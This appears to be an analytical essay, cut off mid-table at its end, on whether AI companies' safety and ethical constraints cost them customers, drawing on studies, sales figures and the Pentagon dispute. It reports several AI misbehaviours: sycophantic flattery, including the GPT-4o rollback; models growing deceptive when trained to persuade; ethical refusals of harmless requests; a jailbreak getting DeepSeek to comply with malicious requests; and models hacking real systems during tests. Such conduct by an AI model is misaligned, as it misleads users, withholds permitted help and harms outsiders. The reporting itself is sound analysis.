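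Most of the research on language models measures something close to stated preference. Users give up nothing by answering a survey, and voting for one of two answers takes only a click. Abandoning a conversation takes a little time, because the user has to start again somewhere else. Only a purchase costs money, and the most useful study of purchases is about coffee rather than language models.

### What people say they would pay

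*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that truthfulness is one of the traits people mention most often when researchers ask what they want from AI. A choice experiment is more demanding than such a question because participants have to give up one good thing to get another. They choose between invented subscription plans whose features and prices the researchers vary at random. If a feature reduces a plan's appeal by *b*, and each extra dollar of monthly price reduces it by *p*, then avoiding the feature is worth *b*/*p* dollars a month.

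*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) applies this method to AI assistants. Participants would pay $11.20 a month to stop other people reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97, about 15% of a $20 subscription, to keep their conversations out of training data. They named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices.

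The largest of these sums is the value users say they place on a kind of privacy that safeguards against misuse can take away. To catch people who use a model to harm others, a company may have to store conversations, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and let its staff read some of them.

People sometimes say they place a high value on privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents were generally willing to give a chatbot their past chats in return for more personal answers, but not their search history, their email or the data on their devices. They answered similarly when the reward was a premium subscription worth $200 a month. But the subscription was hypothetical, which made it easy to refuse, especially for anyone who had no use for it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak.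 The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and participants who used personalised AI bid too much. However, few real labels could remove all doubt about leaks, as this one did.

All these features protect the buyer. Developers most need someone to pay for constraints that protect other people, such as getting a novelist's consent to use their work or making it harder for a stranger to build a weapon, but none of the three studies measured what buyers would pay for those.

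### Votes between anonymous answers

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to find the refusals. The paper distinguishes ethical refusals, which turn a request down as harmful or inappropriate, from technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price.

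| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers. One explanation is that people resent a machine that moralises at them. Another is that the two kinds of refusal compete against different answers. A model that refuses to write a rude joke is probably up against one that wrote it, whereas a model that refuses because it can't look up the gold price may well be up against an invented figure, which some voters will notice.

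Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of all answers, so a penalty of 37 points for each would lower a typical model's overall win rate by about one point. A model that refused one request in ten would lose almost four points.

Many of the refusals were also hard to defend. OpenAI's tool for detecting harmful text did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, some of which were for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time when the tool had not flagged the request, 11% when it had, and 15% when the request was about illegal activity. Voters are a little more forgiving when a refusal is justified, but it still usually loses. The voter is the person who made the request, and someone who wants to break into a computer is unlikely to vote for a model that refused to help.

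The site hides the models' names until people have voted, so voters can't reward a company for its conduct. They can't tell, for example, whether a model was trained only on licensed text. The votes are good evidence that people dislike refusals, but they don't show whether people would support a company that pays writers for its training text.

How a model refuses also affects users' preferences. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate by 9 points. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 480 people rated responses to risky requests. They preferred partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the details someone could act on. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, and the user's motive for less than 0.1%.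 A developer can therefore make a constraint less annoying without dropping it.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more requests than open-source ones but kept larger shares because their answers were better. The weaker open-source models competed mainly for risky requests. If every model had to refuse the same things, the proprietary models would probably gain share. A less scrupulous model can therefore win the requests that a stronger model refuses without winning the rest of the user's work.

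### Flattery

People also have to choose between a model that tells them the truth about themselves and one that takes their side. Here the constraint is honesty, which protects the user, so even a selfish buyer has a reason to want it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI response that either backed them or disagreed. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The version of the paper published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment with another 801 people.

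Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher if it had flattered them, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. After being flattered, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

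These differences probably exaggerate the appeal of flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the unflattering model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no company would sell a model like that. The experiments compare approval with condemnation, and they acknowledge that they had no neutral version. Participants also didn't commit to anything by saying they would use a model again.

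*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled models. One was flattering, one impartial and one challenging, and all were built on the same version of GPT-4o. When asked which model they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 227 people preferred one of the other two models, so a company selling a more honest model could still find many customers. Because the models were unlabelled, the experiment can't show how many people would knowingly choose a flattering one.

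In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to use a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or no model, for three weeks. People given the flattering model found their conversations more helpful than people given the neutral one did, but reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People given the less agreeable models were not significantly more likely to drop out, but all participants were paid to finish.

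People's preferences also change when they stop to think, which a company that counts only immediate reactions will miss. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants' immediate preference was for an ordinary model's answers to personal questions over a retrained model's. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained model more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

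### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made roughly that mistake in April 2025. It had trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because it did well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one.

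OpenAI released the ChatGPT update on April 25. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the model was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate approval, which led to dissatisfaction over time.

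Users seem to have liked the new model in tests but disliked it within days of its release. Perhaps flattery is pleasant at first but becomes embarrassing when repeated. The case gives some support to Daniela Amodei's expectation that customers will punish bad behaviour, since users' complaints brought back a less flattering model in three days.

The complaints are weaker evidence of what people would pay for. Users could complain without leaving ChatGPT, and three days is too short to see an effect on subscriptions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and those who complained may not have been typical. They were also objecting to extreme flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o before the update, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Models with this milder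 flattery stayed on sale.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on an audience's preferences to see what else would change. Two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each text and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in their second method, on the audience's comments as well. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

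The table shows how often each model trained by the second method beat its untrained version, and how often a separate checking model found deception in the trained model's texts.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
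| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases and fell in the other. Some of the lies were small. One pitch for a watch case said it was silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products in the test. The largest increase, from about 17 deceptive posts to 49 in Qwen's social media posts, is more worrying.

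Lying can't account for most of the extra sales. Per thousand contests, Llama's pitches won about 60 more than an even split would give, but only about three more pitches were misleading. Training seems to have made the writing generally more persuasive and slightly less careful about the facts. If so, a scrupulous developer could discard the misleading pitches and keep nearly all of the advantage.

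These results are limited evidence about real customers because the audience was simulated. It saw only the text, so it couldn't examine the watch case, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou note that real users might notice invented claims and penalise them. They also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But these people only chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, and none of them had to use the product.

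The results also depend on how the researchers simulate the audience. When they defined the simulated people by age, income and education instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

### Walking away from a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what users did after a refusal in logs of real conversations. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request one day and answer an almost identical one the next. Kireyev used this randomness to compare how many users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison is fair as long as no unmeasured factor, such as a subtle difference in wording, affected both whether the model refused and whether the user continued.

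The logs covered 15 models, some of which appeared in two collections. Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, 17.4 points. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimate was only 0.2 points, and the data rule out a drop of much more than half a point.

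Results for the same model can also vary with its users. GPT-4o lost 2.9 points in a collection that Kireyev had weighted towards risky requests, but its loss in a sample of general traffic was among the largest in the study. A company therefore can't assume that its own customers will react to a model's refusals as the users in a study did.

Most of these losses are far smaller than the 37 points that an ethical refusal lost in Pasch's votes. The outcomes differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but plausibly many people who would vote against a refusal don't mind it enough to end the conversation. Ending a conversation also doesn't mean cancelling a subscription, since the user may open a new chat a minute later. Some of the users who stay are arguing with the model. In one collection, GPT-3.5 users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too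 uncertain to be sure. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the same request.

### Paying to protect strangers

None of this shows whether people will spend money to protect others. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer demand for Fair Trade*, tested this in 26 American supermarkets. They put a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for the farmers, on the two best-selling coffees in some stores and a meaningless generic label on the same coffees in other stores. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

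The researchers also raised prices. When the more expensive coffee went up by 8%, shoppers bought as much as before, so revenue rose by about 8%. When the cheaper one went up by 9%, shoppers bought 30% less, and revenue fell by about 24%. Some shoppers would pay extra for the farmers' sake, but most of those who had chosen the cheaper coffee would not.

This is evidence against the claim that buyers ignore harm to strangers. If chatbot subscribers behaved like buyers of the more expensive coffee, a company could raise a $20 subscription to $21.60 without losing any subscribers. With a million subscribers, it would collect an extra $19.2 million a year. At the $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid in its settlement, that would cover 6,400 books, a tiny part of a training set.

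The labelled coffee tasted the same as the unlabelled coffee, so Hainmueller and colleagues measured what people would pay for ethics alone. Someone who switches to a model trained on licensed text may have to pay more for worse answers, so the comparison favours the constrained model. The coffee results apply best to a developer that pays for its text and ends up with an equally good model. Such a developer would still have to tell users that it paid, because they can't see the training text the way shoppers can see a label on a bag of coffee.

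### When one buyer chooses for many

A firm that buys accounts for its staff chooses the model before they use it, and the person who signs the contract may never see it refuse a request or flatter a user. This changes which constraints are worth paying for. A bank's analysts might prefer a model that praises their forecasts, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering model. But the bank loses money on bad forecasts, so it has good reason to buy the critical model. It also has trade secrets to protect, so it may care even more than an individual does about who reads its conversations.

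A firm that builds a model into a product for the public can have the opposite interest. Kireyev's examples include companion apps and role-play sites, which need people to keep talking and whose users send many of the risky requests that models refuse. If one of these sites has 100,000 conversations a month, the model refuses something in 5% of them, and each refusal makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to continue, the site loses 500 conversations a month. Kireyev estimates that labelling refusals costs about 30 cents per thousand conversations, so the site can estimate this loss for roughly $30 and decide whether a more permissive model is worth the risk.

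Neither kind of firm gains much from protecting a novelist or the target of a cyberattack. A university that refused to sign a contract until the supplier treated authors fairly would be spending its own money to help strangers, as the shoppers who paid more for coffee did, but its decision would cover thousands of accounts.

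## How suppliers with different scruples have fared in the market

Sales of AI models are poor evidence of why firms chose them, even though those firms spent real money, as did the shoppers who paid extra for Fair Trade coffee. Hainmueller and colleagues could test the label's effect by changing it on the same coffee. Nobody has done the equivalent for language models by selling the same model under two companies' names to see whose reputation attracts more buyers.

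Suppliers with different ethics also differ in capability, prices and computing power. Anthropic has unusually explicit rules for its models, but it also has one of the best models and more than $140 billion in cash and credit. xAI's Grok has looser rules, but it also comes with X, a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Anyone can remove the refusals from a Chinese open-weight model, which also costs far less to use. There are only about half a dozen large suppliers, too few to separate these influences. Causation may also run the other way, since a company that already sells well can better afford to turn customers away.

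### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes an amended filing that added figures for the next three months.

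| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | – | – |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million profit |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, the quarter would have shown a profit.

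Large businesses supply much of this revenue. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and that the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of the revenue in the first six months came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic but also invest in it and rent it computers. People who don't write code contribute much less revenue. Those on the Enterprise plan spend under $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

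Anthropic sold itself on safety and still grew about twelvefold in a year. That refutes the strong form of the argument against waiting, that any firm with scruples about its model's behaviour must lose its customers. Its growth is not evidence about scruples over training data, because Anthropic, like its rivals, trained on scraped text and pirated books.

Anthropic's filing also doesn't show that safety caused the company's sales. Anthropic itself attributes them to several causes. According to Rijo, it tells investors in the filing that Claude follows written rules about safety and honesty, and also that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did. A bank that bought Claude only for the lower price would look the same in the accounts as one that bought it only for its honesty.

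The slowdown in the third quarter is slightly better evidence, because it compares Anthropic with itself. The company had much the same principles in August as in May, but its growth fell by two thirds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to "a rough patch in terms of relative practical model quality". Customers disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, buyers were responding mostly to capability. Mowshowitz also mentions Fable's rules on keeping users' data, which Anthropic had introduced as a safeguard, so a constraint may have lost it some sales too. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

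By November Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead again on some independent tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first when it ran at its highest setting. According to Mowshowitz's reviews of Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and Astra scored 70.3%, although Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

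### What investors paid for

Anthropic's shares went on sale on November 19. Two days earlier, the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 980 million sold at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

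Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders keep just over half of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't simply replace them with managers who care less about safety. Investors bought shares despite this warning, so they evidently didn't think the company's scruples would ruin the business.

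A premium valuation would not necessarily mean that the market prefers safety to speed, though SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests it would. An investor who expects Claude to write most of the world's software would pay a premium even if they thought the safety work was a waste of money. The share price also moved far too much to be a judgment on ethics, since Anthropic's principles can hardly have changed that much in a fortnight. Fortune reported that the price fell below $83 within a week, and then that it was about 45% above that level on December 4.

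### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the American military comes closer to isolating the effect of a scruple, because it concerned two uses of a model that the customer already liked. According to Amodei's (2026) *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of people inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

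Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought such surveillance was incompatible with democracy even when legal. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and offered to work with the department on improving their reliability.

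In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), taking its dates from a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on February 26. By Amodei's account, the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

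On February 27 President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful uses, but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI may therefore have had similar scruples but accepted weaker means of enforcing them. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4, and two days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

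Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes the Pentagon testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises, in Korean, a BBC report from October. According to that report, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many of its systems relied on it, and had meanwhile expanded its work with the same three rivals.

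Several rivals were willing to take the contract, which is consistent with the argument against waiting. But the military needed more than half a year to replace a supplier it wanted to drop, so even an angry customer can struggle to leave quickly. None of this shows whether the department then used a rival's model for either purpose Anthropic had refused.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in March, and on August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against the company. She concluded that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*) and called the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The order still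 let the Pentagon buy its AI elsewhere (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It protected Anthropic from punishment, but not from the ordinary risk that a company with principles will lose customers who dislike its terms.

The department had also excluded Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go to an appeals court in Washington, which sided with the government on September 25 by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law.

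On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has three times overturned panels that sided with the executive. If the decision stands, a developer that openly limits what its model may do for the military risks not only losing the sale but also official exclusion, a penalty no commercial customer can impose.

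### Customers lost and customers gained

The public reacted quickly to the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on February 28. According to figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, which TechCrunch published in March, American downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days, rising by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% on February 28. Almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on the 28th as on the day before. Anthropic said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

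Some people therefore do choose a supplier for how it treats strangers, since few of those who switched can have expected an autonomous weapon to attack them personally. But they gave up very little by switching, because both companies charged $20 a month for a standard subscription and their models were about equally good. Sensor Tower's percentages also compare only one day with the next, so they do not show whether people who deleted the app later reinstalled it. The dispute was not the only reason people subscribed. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier in February, and its tools for programmers were already becoming popular.

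The protest can't explain much of the growth in revenue. If it had brought Anthropic a million new subscribers at $20 a month, and all of them had stayed, they would have paid $60 million in the second quarter, when revenue rose by about $6.9 billion. Even ten million would have accounted for less than a tenth of the increase.

The direct loss was small too. The cancelled contract was worth an estimated $200 million, or little more than one day of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up more than that, "several hundred million dollars", by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Most contractors could keep using Claude for other work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) maintained that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. He offered the department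 Anthropic's models at nominal cost to ease the transition.

Indirect losses are harder to estimate. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the filing's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, so the warning doesn't prove that any customer left. But 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Other investors were keener, and SAN reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, above OpenAI's $852 billion.

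Anthropic survived the refusal, and the visible gains and losses were both minor compared with the rest of its business. The refusal may have slowed its growth by damaging relations with the government, or sped it up slightly through publicity, but nobody can know how 2026 would have gone if Amodei had agreed. The example is also a poor guide for smaller firms, because a company with $5 million in revenue and a $4 million military contract would have risked most of its income by refusing.

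### OpenAI, Google and Grok

Anthropic's rivals have also grown quickly. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million in February 2026, up from 500 million the previous spring. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025 and more than 750 million in February 2026. Neither company is a good example of a supplier without scruples, since both refuse many dangerous requests and signed the same White House accord as Anthropic. Their routes to customers also differ, since Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who has an Android phone, while Anthropic relies much more on programmers. The market has been growing fast enough for all three to gain customers, so one company's growth is weak evidence of whether another's constraints are hurting it.

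xAI provides a sharper contrast. Around New Year 2026, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people.

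Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from about 14% in December to about 18% in January, according to estimates by the research firm Apptopia that Reuters reported in February. So a scandal over harm to strangers didn't drive away enough users to stop Grok from growing. The rise is much weaker evidence that the lax rules attracted users, because Grok's share was already rising steeply, from about 2% a year earlier, and X was promoting it throughout. Some people probably did come for the images, and others may have come out of curiosity about the scandal.

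Governments, unlike customers, restrained Grok. But governments also buy models, and in the same month as the investigations, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would use Grok. A supplier with few scruples can therefore face legal trouble in one country and win business from another country's government because of its permissive terms.

Someone who leaves Grok for Claude may still be indirectly paying Grok's owner, SpaceX, which bought xAI in February and rents computing power to Anthropic. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Three months at that rate would come to $9.3 billion, more than half of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter.

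### Cheap Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in January 2025, days after it released its R1 model. Businesses and programmers then began using more Chinese models too. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models. Chinese open-weight models went from about 1% of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, according to a study it published with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try different models, so the share in the whole market was probably much lower.

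These models also had weaker safeguards. In September 2025 an American government testing centre tried a common trick for getting around refusals on DeepSeek's most secure model and several American ones. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But most people who chose DeepSeek presumably wanted a cheap, capable model they could run on their own machines, and had no malicious requests to make. DeepSeek might have kept nearly all of these users if it had strengthened its refusals without raising its prices.

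Competition from cheap models seems to have reduced what Anthropic can charge more than it has reduced how much it sells. Fried describes the company as a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper ones improve. Some of the competitors may also be customers. By Anthropic's own estimate, between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from people breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, the training of other models on Claude's answers. The total is around ten times the value of the Pentagon contract, which Anthropic gave up on principle. Anthropic presumably made the sales that broke its rules because it couldn't identify the buyers in time.

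The dispute over open-weight models has also isolated Anthropic politically. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, reports that the company refused to sign a July letter supporting open weights, though OpenAI, Google, Meta and hundreds of other companies backed the letter. He and some other critics suspect that Anthropic acted out of self-interest. Customers who agree may see the refusal as a reason to avoid Claude, so the same act can improve a company's moral reputation with some buyers and damage it with others.

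### Adobe's permitted pictures

No maker of a leading language model accepted a limit on training data, so those models offer no evidence of how one affects sales. The best commercial example is Firefly, a family of image models that Adobe launched in 2023. Adobe trained it on its own library of stock pictures, openly licensed work and out-of-copyright images. It advertises the models as "commercially safe" and promises some business customers that it will cover their costs if somebody sues over an image.

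Adobe trained Firefly on images it had permission to use, and found a way to sell that to customers who might not care about artists. An advertising agency that uses Firefly is less likely to end up in court, so it has a selfish reason to accept slightly worse pictures. By Adobe's count, people had made more than 22 billion images and other items with Firefly by April 2025. However, Adobe also put the models into Photoshop, which designers were already paying for, so many of them may have used Firefly because it was convenient.

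That same month Adobe began offering image models from OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs inside the Firefly app. It presented them as a way to explore ideas and kept recommending its own models for finished commercial work. This suggests that training on permitted data wasn't enough to keep customers from wanting models whose makers had accepted no such limit. A designer can now sketch with another company's model and produce the final advertisement with Adobe's, and Adobe earns money from both. Keeping a constrained product costs a supplier much less when it also sells other companies' models than when it relies on that product alone.

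Even Firefly's training data was less clean than the label implied. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images had come from image generators, including Midjourney, because people had uploaded such images to Adobe's stock library. Some photographers also complained that they had uploaded their work before anyone mentioned AI. Adobe had a legal right to use the pictures, but it hadn't asked each photographer whether they wanted their work used to train a product that would compete with them.

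### Reputation and conduct

Calling Anthropic the scrupulous supplier is also problematic. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

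Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. The public views these three developers very differently, but all of them let a model attack outsiders who had not consented.

Counting incidents is not a valid way to rank the companies, because a developer that runs more tests will have more accidents, and one that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic said it would work with the outside evaluator METR on an independent review, which is to its credit, but isolating the test properly would have been better for the victims. A buyer who wants to reward good conduct would need to know how each company isolates its tests and how soon it tells the people its models have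 harmed. Sales figures can reflect these practices only if buyers know about them.

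## Whether competition wears down a developer's restraint

A company can keep weakening its safety commitments without losing its customers or its reputation for caution. Anthropic's sales in 2026 show that a scrupulous developer can grow quickly, but not how long its scruples will last. The safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023 are better evidence of that, because anyone can compare a new version with the old one.

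### The promise to pause

In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it wasn't ready with the safeguards for the next level of risk. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make the model's parameters very hard for criminals to steal. It could release the model only if experts who attacked the safeguards failed to get seriously dangerous help. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government proposals, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

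Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose one, a rule it said was meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its rules and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But Anthropic's board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors, so nobody outside the company could hold it to these commitments.

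| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
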